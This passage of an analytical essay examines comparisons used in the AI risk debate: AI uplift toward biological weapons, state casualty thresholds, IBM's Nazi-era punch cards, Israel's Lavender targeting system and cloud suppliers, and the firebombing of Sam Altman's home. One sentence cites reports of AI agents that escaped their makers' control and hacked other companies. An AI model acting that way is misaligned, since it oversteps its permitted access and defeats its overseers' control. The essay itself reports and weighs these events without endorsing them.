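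Amodei's essay makes a stronger claim about models of the same period. He writes that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that AI was "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. For the trial's three central tasks together, Hong and colleagues put the plausible range between 0.69 and 2.35, which is compatible with doubling but makes tripling unlikely for novices like theirs. The two findings may not conflict, because Amodei does not say which areas Anthropic measured or who the users were.

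The trial's most important limitation is that its newest models came out in August 2025, and the models of late 2026 are far more capable. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that the latest AI could do.

Companies have assessed their own models more recently. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September 2026, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which concerns help with weapons that already exist. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, which concerns new kinds of weapon. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with that judgement but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in capability. Anthropic was also assessing its own products. Outsiders would learn more from a repeat of the trial with current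 models than from another system card.

### What else stands in an attacker's way

Even if AI does supply skill, an attacker needs other things. Bleek thinks that fixing any one weakness in Aum's biological programme would have left several others, each enough to make it fail. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, adds that cults may be the groups least suited to such work, because a paranoid and fantasy-prone atmosphere is bad for scientific judgement. Members of such a group may not take good advice from an AI model. A chatbot would not have removed the strong reasons Asahara's followers had to tell him what he wanted to hear.

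The objection that other obstacles would remain holds for an AI that helps with only one part of an attack, but it weakens as the AI helps with more. Suppose a group must overcome five separate obstacles to carry out an attack and has a one-in-ten chance at each. Its chance of overcoming all five is one in 100,000. If AI removes one obstacle, the chance rises to one in 10,000, which is ten times higher but still very small. If AI removes three, the chance rises to one in 100.

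Even a small chance of success may be too high. If a successful attack would kill a million people, a one-in-10,000 chance amounts to 100 expected deaths per attempt, five times as many as Aum's sarin attacks caused. This is the reasoning behind the common reply that one success is enough. Danzig compared the danger from cults to Russian roulette, in which most chambers are empty and then one "turns out to be loaded". His study treats Aum's failures as a warning, because the sect kept going through accidents and humiliations that would have discouraged most people. Tomomasa Nakagawa, Asahara's doctor, told the researchers that Aum would have been making sarin in large quantities within a few more years.

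"One success is enough" is a reason to care about small probabilities, but it doesn't establish whether AI has raised the chance of success by a tenth or a hundredfold. Governments need to know the size of the increase, because textbooks and search engines also raise the chance a little and nobody proposes to license them. Only evidence of the kind Hong and colleagues collected can show how much AI adds.

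Amodei thinks critics neglect one objection, that people who want to kill may not choose this method. It is slow, it could infect the attacker, and it doesn't suit the military fantasies that many killers have. He thinks an attack probably wouldn't happen as soon as one became widely possible. But he considers this weak protection, because motives change and an unusual one needs to arise only once. There is a little evidence that people ask AI for this kind of help. Israel National News reports that Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had stopped a user who wanted help planning experiments with bird flu. The report doesn't include the user's intentions, and a legitimate scientist might ask for something similar.

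### Thresholds in company rules and state law

The image of a small group with an AI model has shaped policy more directly than any other comparison in this debate. AI companies write it into the frameworks they use to decide which precautions a model needs. Anthropic has applied stricter safeguards to its leading models since Claude Opus 4 in 2025, because it believed they were close to being able to help someone with a general scientific education make a biological weapon. These safeguards include a separate program that detects and blocks dangerous answers. Amodei says the program accounts for close to 5 per cent of the cost of running some models, and he fears that competitors will leave it out to save money. A company also cannot run such a program on a model that anyone can download, which is why Gates singled out open source AI in his letter.

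State lawmakers had to choose a casualty threshold for catastrophic risk from AI. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 but signed a milder successor, SB 53, in September 2025. SB 53 covers the risk that a single incident involving an advanced model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than a billion dollars of damage. It lists expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon as one way this could happen. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act, with a threshold of 100 people, a few months before SB 53 became law. New York's governor later signed it after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to California's law. OpenAI's 2025 framework uses the term "severe harm" only for much larger disasters.

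Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports a survey in which 272 researchers put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 from AI-enabled weapons and similar capabilities at 12 per cent, even with efforts to prevent it.

| Where the definition appears | People harmed | Or damage |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
| New York's RAISE Act, as first passed | At least 100 dead or seriously injured | At least $1 billion |
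| OpenAI's 2025 framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| The survey of 272 researchers | More than 1 million dead | More than $100 billion |

The 12 per cent also covers attacks that kill nobody but cost 100 billion dollars, so quoting it as the chance of a million deaths is a misreading. California's threshold is close to the scale of Aum's subway attack, which killed 13 people, left thousands needing treatment, and would probably have met it. A legislator can support such a law without believing predictions of a billion deaths or extinction.

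The laws are also weaker than the fear might suggest. SB 53 requires large AI companies to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state, but it does not forbid them to release a dangerous model. Amodei supported both laws and thinks stricter rules on biological weapons may soon be needed. He also favours requiring companies that sell made-to-order genetic material to check what their customers are buying, which would not involve regulating AI models. Danzig's findings suggest that policing could help too, since even half-hearted police work repeatedly disrupted Aum.

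The United States has built policy around Aum once before. After 1995, American security agencies came to expect that future terrorists would be religious, apocalyptic and armed with chemical weapons. Specialists still argue over whether that expectation led the agencies to underestimate more conventional methods before September 2001, when 19 men with knives hijacked four airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people.

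## IBM, Gaza and the charge that present AI serves mass killing

Aum Shinrikyo had to make its weapons in secret, but a government can buy much of what it needs from ordinary companies. Some critics of the AI industry think these sales deserve more attention than terrorists or a future superintelligence. Their historical example is IBM, the American company whose punch-card machines handled records for Nazi Germany. The current case they cite most often is Israel's use of AI and cloud computing in Gaza.

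### What IBM supplied and what it knew

Before computers, large offices kept records as holes in cards, which electrical machines could count and sort. Herman Hollerith, an American engineer, developed the system for the US census. In 1910 he licensed it to a German firm, Dehomag, which later became an IBM subsidiary. In an article for JNS, a Jewish news service, the American journalist Edwin Black explains that a clerk could use the cards to count everyone in a town, or just the Jews, the bankers or the people born in Warsaw.

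Black's book *IBM and the Holocaust* (2001) argues that IBM, under its chief executive Thomas J. Watson, knowingly gave the Nazis this power. According to a Los Angeles Times review (2001), his central claim is that detailed censuses using IBM systems let the Nazis quickly identify and locate the Jews they meant to deport and kill. Black also says the machines tracked trains, ghettos and camp prisoners. He accepts that the Holocaust would have happened without IBM, but thinks the machines made it faster and larger.

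His case against Watson depends on how IBM did business. The company rented out its machines instead of selling them, and only IBM made the cards, which customers could use just once. Such a supplier has many chances to learn what a customer is doing.

In a statement printed by TheBlaze (2012), IBM condemns the Nazis' crimes and "any actions which aided their unspeakable acts". The company also says that people have known for decades that the Nazis used Hollerith machines, and that Dehomag, like hundreds of other foreign-owned firms, came under Nazi control before and during the war.

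Historians generally accept that Nazi offices used punch-card machines. Götz Aly and Karl-Heinz Roth documented this in 1984, and the Los Angeles Times reviewer complains that Black mentions their study only in his notes and bibliography. Historians disagree about how much difference the machines made. Black compares the Netherlands, where punch-card systems were well established and the Germans murdered about 73 per cent of the Jews, with France, where the resistance member René Carmille sabotaged the system and about 25 per cent died. But the two countries differed in many other ways, including that the Dutch already had an unusually thorough population register and that part of France remained unoccupied until late 1942. Elsewhere the Germans often got lists of Jews from local sources and needed no census.

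A review in Times Higher Education accuses Black of "backshadowing", which means judging people as if they should have known how events would end. This objection is a fair defence of someone who rented a tabulator to a German office in 1933, but a weaker one of Watson, who was still bargaining with Dehomag over machines in annexed Austria in September 1939, when Germany had just invaded Poland. Nobody could yet have known about the death camps, but newspapers had been reporting the persecution of German Jews for six years.

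Roemmer (2021), a historian in Hamburg and one of Black's harshest critics, withdrew his charge that Black's chapters on prisoner cards were "manipulative". He wrote that he had never had evidence for it. His retraction helps Black's reputation but doesn't settle how many people died because of the cards.

### Cantrill's lesson for AI

Black himself has applied the story to today's technology companies. In a 2021 article with the same title as his book, *IBM and the Holocaust*, he asks what a regime like Hitler's could do with modern devices. In 2023 the software engineer Bryan Cantrill, in *What punch cards teach us about AI risk*, used the book to argue against fear of extinction from AI.

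Cantrill starts by observing that genocide requires organisation and communication. Technology has helped with both, through tabulators in the Holocaust, radio in Rwanda and Facebook in Myanmar. He thinks IBM was wrong to supply tabulators to the Nazis for profit, but not that anybody should have stopped their development in the 1920s. He concludes that the danger of AI is also a human problem, that fears of AI destroying humanity by itself are "worse than nonsense", and that anyone who wants to prohibit certain programs is deluded. He criticises the "effective accelerationists" almost as harshly for refusing to consider any harm from technology. He wants to enforce existing laws, which forbid people to make a biological weapon even if a chatbot told them to.

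The part about IBM is persuasive, but the conclusion about extinction doesn't follow from it. A tabulator sorted the cards that someone fed into it, so we can't learn from its history whether a machine that makes plans and acts on them would be dangerous without a human villain. People organised every past genocide, but no machine of the time could have taken their place. A reader could accept all of Black's book and still think that superintelligence will probably kill us, or that it won't.

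Cantrill's account also casts doubt on his remedy. He reports that a Treasury investigator, Harold Carter, had plenty of evidence in 1943 that IBM was violating the Trading with the Enemy Act, but that Watson had supported the Allied war effort so thoroughly that nobody could act against him. Renting tabulators to Germany had also been legal before the United States entered the war. Critics of today's suppliers face a similar difficulty, because much of what they object to is the lawful sale of services to a recognised government.

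### Lavender and "Where's Daddy?"

On 7 October 2023 Hamas and its allies killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and took some 250 hostages. Israel's war in Gaza followed. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’*, an investigation based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with the army's AI systems. He did not name them. The process they described went roughly like this:

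1. Software called Lavender used surveillance data to score people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants.
2. In the first weeks of the war it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects.
3. An officer often spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the suspect was a man.
4. A second program, "Where's Daddy?", told the army when the suspect had entered his family's home.
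5. The air force bombed the home, often at night with the family inside.

The officers said the army would accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant. For a senior commander it sometimes accepted more than 100, according to the copy of the investigation in the AI Incident Database.

Fortune (2024) reported a 90 per cent accuracy rate for Lavender, but cautioned that the sources were unnamed and their claims unverified. If the rate held for all 37,000 suspects, about 3,700 of them were not militants. The army did not bomb everyone on the list, so this is not a count of deaths.

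Even a perfectly accurate Lavender would have led to many civilian deaths, because commanders chose to strike men at home and decided how many relatives and neighbours could die with them. This part of Abraham's account supports Cantrill's view that the danger comes from what people order machines to do.

The Israeli military rejected the account the day it appeared, denying that it used any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives, according to The Washington Times (2024). It told *The Guardian* that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, in a reply quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024). *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, concludes that the evidence suggests the army valued speed over accuracy, but that outsiders cannot fully check the claims without access to its systems.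 Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four of the digital tools used in Gaza relied on faulty data and risked leading Israeli forces to break the laws of war.

Abraham and Rachel Szor returned to the subject in *NAZA*, a documentary that opened in Venice in September 2026. It draws on accounts from 24 anonymous Israeli soldiers and intelligence staff. According to WBOI's *Cloaked in anonymity, Israeli soldiers describe mass civilian killings in 'NAZA'* (2026), a review of the film, the army approved 500 civilian deaths for one important target. When Abraham asks an interviewee whether Israel is committing genocide, the man replies, "Yes. Completely." According to the film, more than 73,000 Palestinians have been killed.

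The military answered that "human personnel only" select and approve strikes, in a statement reported in The Times of Israel's *IDF rejects testimonies in Israeli-made documentary about AI-powered killing in Gaza*. Abraham's sources also describe a person approving each name, but they say the approval meant very little. The army's logs would show how long officers spent on each suspect and how often they refused approval.

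The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* objects that only one interviewee supports the film's figure of 500, and that the filmmakers didn't ask the military to respond before releasing the film, which is a good reason to treat the figure with caution. The Jewish Chronicle's *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel* objects to the film's title, the Hebrew military acronym for collateral damage. It argues that the title sounds to foreigners like a fusion of "Nazi" and "Gaza", and so makes an atrocity comparison before the film begins. The article adds that international law requires armies to estimate civilian deaths, and that the estimates exist to reduce those deaths. But an estimate protects civilians only if a high number stops the strike, and the film's witnesses say that strikes often went ahead despite very high numbers.

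### "The killer robots are already here"

In October 2026 The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* used this reporting to make an argument about AI risk. The article begins with Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and Evan Hubinger's estimate of the chance of extinction, then says that "the killer robots are already here and helping to commit genocides", and that they do so because they follow human orders. It makes much the same case as Cantrill, but it uses a present example and doesn't mention IBM.

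Unlike Cantrill, the article concedes that the researchers' fears can't be completely dismissed. It calls AI the most dangerous technology since nuclear weapons. It calls for governments to nationalise AI companies and agree on international controls, and for courts to punish people who use AI to commit war crimes. A month earlier, the same magazine, The Nation, had published *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, which cites AI agents that escaped their makers' control and hacked other companies as a reason to be afraid. The two articles differ in emphasis but are compatible.

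"Killer robots" is a loose description of Lavender, which marked names, while people ordered the strikes and flew the aircraft. In *AI weapons systems are already here*, Kenneth Roth, a former head of Human Rights Watch, calls the metaphor deceptive, though he thinks the officers' approval was so perfunctory that an algorithm was in effect deciding who would die. If he is right, the officers were not only obedient but had also stopped checking a system they knew made mistakes, which is a failure that people who fear extinction from AI worry about too.

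### What the courts have decided

The article treats genocide in Gaza as a fact. The 1948 Genocide Convention defines the crime as certain acts, including killing, committed with intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group in whole or in part. Neither a very high death toll nor proof of war crimes is therefore enough to prove genocide.

South Africa brought a case against Israel under the convention in December 2023 at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states. The court has issued three binding orders for provisional measures, which are meant to protect rights while a case continues. DIRCO's *South Africa submits dossier to the ICJ on Israel’s non-compliance* (2026), a statement from South Africa's foreign ministry, correctly says that the court found a real and imminent risk of irreparable harm to Palestinians' right to protection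 from genocide. That is not a finding that Israel has committed genocide. Joan Donoghue, the court's president at the time of the first order, later explained that the court had not decided whether the accusation was plausible, only that the Palestinians had a plausible right to protection.

A final judgment is years away. According to the South African Presidency's *Presidency notes ICJ order of 21 May 2026*, South Africa has until November 2027 to file its next written argument and Israel has until May 2029 to answer it.

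A UN commission of inquiry found in September 2025 that Israel had committed genocide, and Amnesty International's *Israel/OPT* (2026) says that Israel is still committing it. Both investigations are serious, but neither body is a court. Israel rejects the charge and, according to The Citizen, calls South Africa's case "propaganda". The former prime minister Naftali Bennett, responding to *NAZA*, said that "a terrible war is not genocide". An accurate version of the magazine's sentence would say that AI has reportedly helped Israel choose targets in a war that a UN commission and Amnesty call genocide, that Israel denies the charge, and that the ICJ has yet to rule.

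### The campaign at Microsoft

Some of the people who make this accusation work for the suppliers. Microsoft employees organised as No Azure for Apartheid, Azure being the company's cloud service. In April 2025 an employee interrupted Microsoft's 50th anniversary event, and the company fired that employee and another protester (TRT World, *Microsoft disables Israeli defence ministry's use of its cloud, AI services*). In May Microsoft (2025) announced that two reviews had found "no evidence" that the Israeli military had used the company's technology to harm people in Gaza, but admitted that it couldn't see what customers did on their own servers.

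On 6 August 2025 *The Guardian*, +972 and the Hebrew outlet Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's electronic intelligence agency, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls a day on Microsoft's Azure cloud platform. Intelligence sources said officers had used the calls to prepare air strikes. Seven weeks later Microsoft's president, Brad Smith (2025), told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had therefore disabled some of the cloud and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

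The final report came in June 2026. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* promises stricter checks before the company signs national security contracts, regular reviews when circumstances change, and a way for employees to raise concerns anonymously. Microsoft still sells the ministry software, cloud storage and AI services. The investigators could not say whether the calls had helped to choose targets, because they never looked at the stored data, which Microsoft considers private to the customer. The data may also have moved, since The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026) cites reports that Unit 8200 planned to transfer it to Amazon.

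No Azure for Apartheid says its pressure led to the departure of the head of Microsoft Israel in May 2026, and calls him a war criminal in Truthout's *Microsoft Ousts Head of Israeli Branch Over Use of Tech to Spy*. Smith instead thanked *The Guardian*. The order of events favours Smith's account, since months of protest led to a finding of no evidence, while leaked documents led to a suspension within weeks. But the protests may have encouraged people to leak, and they gave Microsoft a reason to take the report seriously.

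Investors want Microsoft to report on whether its human rights checks work, a narrower demand that doesn't require deciding whether the war is genocide. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) notes that journalists found the misuse after the company's first review had missed it. The proposal won over 26 per cent of the vote in 2025, and shareholders are due to vote on it again on 8 December 2026.

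### The campaign at Google

Google's workers have had less success. In 2021 Google and Amazon signed a $1.2 billion contract with Israel called Project Nimbus. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that the contract forbids the companies from shutting down their services in Israel or denying them to particular government bodies. Microsoft had signed no such contract, so it was freer to withdraw. Google says its work for Israel is not aimed at highly sensitive or classified military tasks connected with weapons or intelligence.

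Google fired employees who protested against Nimbus in 2024. In February 2025 it dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons and surveillance, and in April 2026 it announced an agreement for classified work with the Pentagon. In the spring of 2026, members of a trade union at Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory in London, voted by 98 per cent to seek recognition. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* quotes an employee who argues that even purely administrative uses of their work make genocide "cheaper, faster and more efficient". Black says much the same about punch cards. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that by December the union was preparing for an election among about 1,200 staff.

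Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who had worked on electricity grids, resigned that October. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, contrasts her reasons with speculation about an AI apocalypse. According to HR NEWS, in *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*, she told an interviewer that the danger comes from "a specific human choice" and that attention to rogue models lets the company's leaders escape blame. Breese credits her with helping to force Google to back down from gagging former staff, but the contracts she objected to remain in place.

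### What the comparison with IBM adds

Liguori and Coxon both left leading AI companies on moral grounds within six weeks of each other, but their claims need different kinds of evidence. Liguori says that Google is complicit in something happening now, and contracts, server logs and emails could support or refute much of that. Coxon's warning is about something that hasn't happened, so it depends on theories about AI and experiments with weaker systems. Liguori's accusation is easier to settle in principle, though that doesn't make it more or less serious. In practice, the army and the companies hold most of the records and have reasons not to release them.

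The accusation against IBM has several parts, and Microsoft's case matches some of them better than others.

| What the accusation requires | IBM and Nazi Germany | Microsoft and the Israeli military |
|---|---|---|
| The company supplied the customer | Yes, through Dehomag | Yes, by its own account |
| The product helped to select people to kill | Historians dispute how much | Intelligence sources say so, but Microsoft has not examined the data |
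| Head office knew | Black says so and IBM denies it | Microsoft says its senior executives did not know what Unit 8200 stored |
| The company could have withdrawn | Yes, until Germany took control of the subsidiary | Yes, and in 2025 it partly did |
| The customer committed genocide | Yes | The ICJ has not ruled |

The closest similarity, which campaigners could make more use of, is that IBM rented out its machines, as cloud companies do now. A company that rents out computing can cut a customer off, as Microsoft showed, whereas one that sells a rifle loses control of it. This makes it harder for the computing supplier to say that it isn't responsible for what its customers do.

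None of this shows what data Unit 8200 kept on servers in the Netherlands. IBM's history can suggest which records to look for, such as those showing when head office learned of a use and what it did next, but a suspicious auditor would ask for the same records without knowing that history. Invoking IBM adds the assumption that the customer resembles Nazi Germany. That assumption is the hardest part of the accusation to prove and the most offensive to many Israelis. Scholars who defend careful Holocaust analogies would expect a separate argument for it.

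In a similar but less famous case, Dutch judges in 2005 convicted the businessman Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes for selling Saddam Hussein's government a chemical that it turned into mustard gas. They held that Iraq had committed genocide against the Kurds, but acquitted him of complicity in it because prosecutors hadn't proved he knew that Iraq intended to destroy them. By that standard, a supplier can be guilty of complicity in war crimes without proof that it knew of a genocide. Campaigners against Microsoft and Google could cite his case without comparing anyone to the Nazis, but they would still have to prove what the companies knew.

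## The attack on Sam Altman's home and the dispute over language

The Microsoft and Google workers who accused their employers of complicity in mass killing protested, joined unions and resigned. Prosecutors say another opponent of the AI industry, a 20-year-old from Texas who feared human extinction, tried to kill Sam Altman with a firebomb on 10 April 2026. The attack injured nobody, but people soon began to blame it on the language of AI's critics and to compare those critics to terrorists, as a newsletter commenter had done with AI developers in 2024.

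### The case against Daniel Moreno-Gama

The fullest public account is an FBI agent's sworn statement supporting the federal charges. In *Criminal Complaint*, Villalobos (2026) writes that Daniel Moreno-Gama travelled from Texas to San Francisco and at about 3:37 a.m. threw a lit Molotov cocktail at two neighbouring houses that Altman owns, setting fire to the top of a driveway gate. At about 5 a.m. he reached OpenAI's headquarters and struck the glass doors with a chair. Security staff said he told them he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there and found more incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene and a lighter.

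They also found a three-part document that he apparently wrote. The first part, "Your Last Warning", says he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and that if he was going to urge others to kill, he had to "lead by example". It also lists names and addresses of people who run, oversee or invest in AI companies. The second part is about "our impending extinction". The third is a letter telling Altman that if he survived, he should take it as a divine sign to redeem himself.

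The federal charges are attempted destruction of property with explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and possession of an unregistered firearm, a term that in American law covers firebombs. Courthouse News' *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO’s home* reports eight state charges as well, including two of attempted murder. Moreno-Gama has pleaded not guilty to the federal and state charges, according to *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame.

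Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026) reported that federal prosecutors were treating the attack as domestic terrorism. The U.S. Attorney's Office's announcement, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), is more cautious, saying prosecutors will do so "if the evidence shows" that the attacker wanted to change public policy or coerce officials. The legal definition of terrorism requires such an aim, which should be easier to show here than it would be in a case against AI developers.

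Moreno-Gama's parents called him a loving person in a mental illness crisis and said they had been trying to get him effective treatment. His public defender, Diamond Ward, described the case as "a property crime at best". The district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, replied that the evidence showed an intent to murder. She also said in the spring that she had seen no sign of mental illness. That statement looks weaker since a hearing on 8 July, described in ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The court heard that Moreno-Gama has a diagnosis that would qualify him for diversion, in which a judge suspends a prosecution while the defendant gets treatment. Ward said Moreno-Gama had been in acute psychosis during the attack, but that the defence was not seeking diversion for now. The judge set a preliminary hearing, which tests whether there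 is enough evidence for a trial, for 19 August.

A person who is ill can still plan an attack. The suspect had checked into a San Francisco hotel four days before the attack. In June, police were looking for a young woman who had phoned the hotel to ask for a late checkout for him, and they thought she might be a co-conspirator, according to Maxwell (2026), in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*.

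Two days after the firebombing, someone fired a shot from a moving car near Altman's home, and early reports called it a second attack. The Advocate's *Texas suspect charged in firebombing of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s San Francisco home* reports that police arrested two people on suspicion of negligently discharging a firearm. Police did not tie the incident to Altman, and OpenAI said it was unrelated.

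### The suspect's connection with PauseAI

Moreno-Gama belonged to the Discord server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to training the most powerful AI systems, and posted 34 messages there. PauseAI says that he had no role in the organisation and that none of the messages explicitly called for violence, though one was ambiguous (Lozano and Oyekanmi, *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman*, 2026). It banned him after the attack and said that "violence against anyone is antithetical to everything we stand for" (Artvoice, *Daniel Moreno-Gama Was Arrested Outside OpenAI With Kerosene And A Hit List*, 2026).

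He had also written about extinction on Substack, and his Instagram name was "butlerian_jihadist", after a war against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels. Before the attack he told the makers of a podcast, *The Last Invention*, that AI would probably end the human race. The Wall Street Journal reported that, in online messages, he had called for "Luigi-ing" tech executives. The term refers to Luigi Mangione, the man charged with murdering the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare in 2024, a case unrelated to AI.

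Zvi Mowshowitz, who also fears that AI could cause human extinction, admits that nobody knows how much PauseAI's language influenced Moreno-Gama, or to what extent he joined because he already thought that way. But in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, he still thinks a few people who worry about AI have been careless with their language, and that one of them has some association with this attack.

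### Who got the blame

Hindustan Times' *Who is Daniel Alejandro Moreno-Gama?* quotes a blog post Altman wrote that night, in which he said he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives". He mentioned an "incendiary article" about him from a few days before, probably a *New Yorker* piece about whether people could trust him. He also called for everyone to de-escalate and said he welcomed valid criticism. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, called some of the conversation about AI irresponsible.

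Altman deserves a good deal of latitude because someone had just attacked his home. But the article he mentioned was about his character, not extinction, and nothing in the criminal complaint connects the suspect with it. Lehane's remark is harder to excuse because it is so general. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed a warning about extinction in 2023, so the company needs to say which statements it considers irresponsible. Otherwise, people may take the remark as a request to stop criticising OpenAI.

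Commentators hostile to the AI safety movement went further and said that claims about extinction logically lead to violence. They argued that people who really believe a company is about to kill their children will eventually try to stop it by force, and that the movement's leaders are therefore either insincere or dangerous.

In *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, Jordyn Abrams (2026) compares apocalyptic talk about AI with that of the Islamic State. She argues that the group used a vision of the end of the world to create urgency and justify brutality, since ordinary moral rules no longer seem to apply in the last days. She makes a similar point about white supremacists who commit attacks to hasten the collapse of society. Her other examples, which are closer to AI, are Theodore Kaczynski, who bombed people to bring down industrial society, and the Zizians,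 a small group linked to six deaths whose leader came to see AI as a threat to humanity.

Unlike most of these comparisons, hers identifies a relation between belief and action: people who expect the end of the world become more willing to take extreme measures. That could well be true of some people who fear AI, but the comparison fails in other ways. The Islamic State's leaders told their followers to kill, and paid, trained and armed them to do it, while the best-known people who warn of extinction tell their followers not to. The Islamic State also looked forward to a final battle and tried to bring it about, as the white supremacists try to bring about collapse, whereas people who fear AI want to prevent the end of the world.

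Abrams mostly blames the heads of AI companies, who describe catastrophe and then race towards the technology that they say might cause it. She doesn't claim that AI's critics are terrorists. One of her examples is Altman, who told a Senate hearing that his worst fear was that the industry would cause significant harm to the world. Her article therefore includes Altman, whose home was firebombed, among those whose rhetoric may have contributed. She says that leaders must be open about risks but avoid "doomerism", and that the narrative should rest on facts and not fear. That is good advice if the facts are reassuring, but someone who puts the chance of extinction above one in ten can't make that number comforting by stating it calmly.

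*The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) reports that five days after the firebombing, a man slipped into Anthropic's lobby behind an employee and told a guard that a top executive was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone. Another man, who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name, allegedly threatened to skin employees' children. He was angry about an alleged theft, not extinction. On the other side of the debate, Gary Marcus, an AI critic who later proposed a boycott of OpenAI and Anthropic, said that an investor had called for violence against him.

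### The argument from stakes to violence

The inference that hostile commentators attribute to the movement can be written out in five steps:

1. Extinction would be worse than any genocide.
2. People were right to use lethal force against Nazi Germany to stop a genocide.
3. So people may use at least as much force to prevent extinction.
4. AI companies are risking extinction.
5. So an individual may attack the people who run them.

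A LessWrong commenter made the point in step 1 when replying to a question about violence against AI companies, noting that even the Nazis would not have caused extinction. This is correct as a remark about numbers. Most people who fear extinction also accept step 4, so those who reject the conclusion need to explain what goes wrong in between.

Step 3 assumes that the right to use force grows with the size of the evil. In most accounts of justified force, it also depends on whether force is likely to work, whether there is a peaceful alternative, whether the targets are responsible for the threat, and who has the authority to decide. Nearly all the force used against Nazi Germany came from states at war with it. The best-known exception is the bomb that Georg Elser, a carpenter, planted in a Munich beer hall in November 1939. It exploded 13 minutes after Hitler left and killed eight people.

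Many people admire Elser for trying to kill Hitler, and comparing AI companies with the Nazis invites listeners to think of a man almost everyone would have been glad to see assassinated. But Elser lived in a dictatorship that had abolished free elections, a free press and independent courts. Opponents of OpenAI can sue it, campaign against it and vote for candidates who would ban superintelligence. Hitler's role in Germany was also unique, whereas several companies in at least two countries are building advanced AI, and the others would carry on if OpenAI lost its chief executive.

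Some simple arithmetic shows why the stakes cannot settle the matter. Suppose that an act changes the probability of extinction by Δ*p*. With about eight billion people alive, the change in expected deaths is

8,000,000,000 × Δ*p*

If an attack lowered the probability by one in a million, it would save 8,000 lives on average, and a person who looked only at this number could justify almost anything. But if the attack raised the probability by the same amount, perhaps by discrediting the people who want a treaty, 8,000 more people would die on average. The stakes magnify the effect in either direction, and nobody can reliably predict which direction it would take.

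Mowshowitz is confident that violence is immoral, would be immoral even if it worked, and hurts a cause more than anything else could. Yudkowsky and Soares have also said that violence is wrong and fails. Some critics are suspicious of the claim that violence fails, because it seems to imply that violence would be fine if it worked. Mowshowitz calls that standard crazy. He thinks people talk about effectiveness because nearly everyone already agrees that violence is immoral, while its ineffectiveness isn't obvious.

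There is decent evidence that terrorism usually fails. The political scientist Max Abrahms examined 28 groups in 2006 and found that they had achieved about 7 per cent of their policy aims. But some attacks partly succeed. In 2009 an anti-abortion extremist murdered George Tiller, one of the few American doctors who performed late abortions, and Tiller's family closed his clinic for good. Another organisation opened a new one in the same building four years later, but until then the murderer had part of what he wanted. It is therefore risky to argue against violence only on the grounds that it fails, because someone may become convinced that his own attack would be the exception. The moral reason not to carry it out has to be strong enough on its own.

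Yudkowsky's critics object more specifically to his 2023 article in *Time* magazine, which said that governments enforcing an international ban on advanced AI should be willing to destroy an illegal data centre by airstrike. Such a strike could kill people or start a war, but it differs from a firebomb in ways that matter to most people who aren't pacifists. States would agree on the rule and announce it beforehand, and a company could avoid the airstrike by obeying. Mowshowitz makes the same exception for the state's enforcement of the law. People may reasonably think the proposal is reckless, but it doesn't authorise individuals to carry out attacks.

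### Which words to give up

Mowshowitz wants people to stop calling others "murderers" or "evil", and above all "mass murderers" or "child murderers". He also wants them to stop responding to an attack by asking what anyone expected, saying the companies brought it on themselves, or describing violence as the inevitable result of failing to stop the companies. He asks for this even when the speaker thinks the words are accurate, because they do little to persuade anyone and carry a good deal of risk. He makes an exception for people who are legally murderers.

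This is nearly the reverse of Geoffrey Miller's proposal on LessWrong to call AI developers evil. Miller wanted people to ostracize the developers, not attack them. But a speaker can't control which a listener chooses, and a listener who is ill or already violent may not notice the difference.

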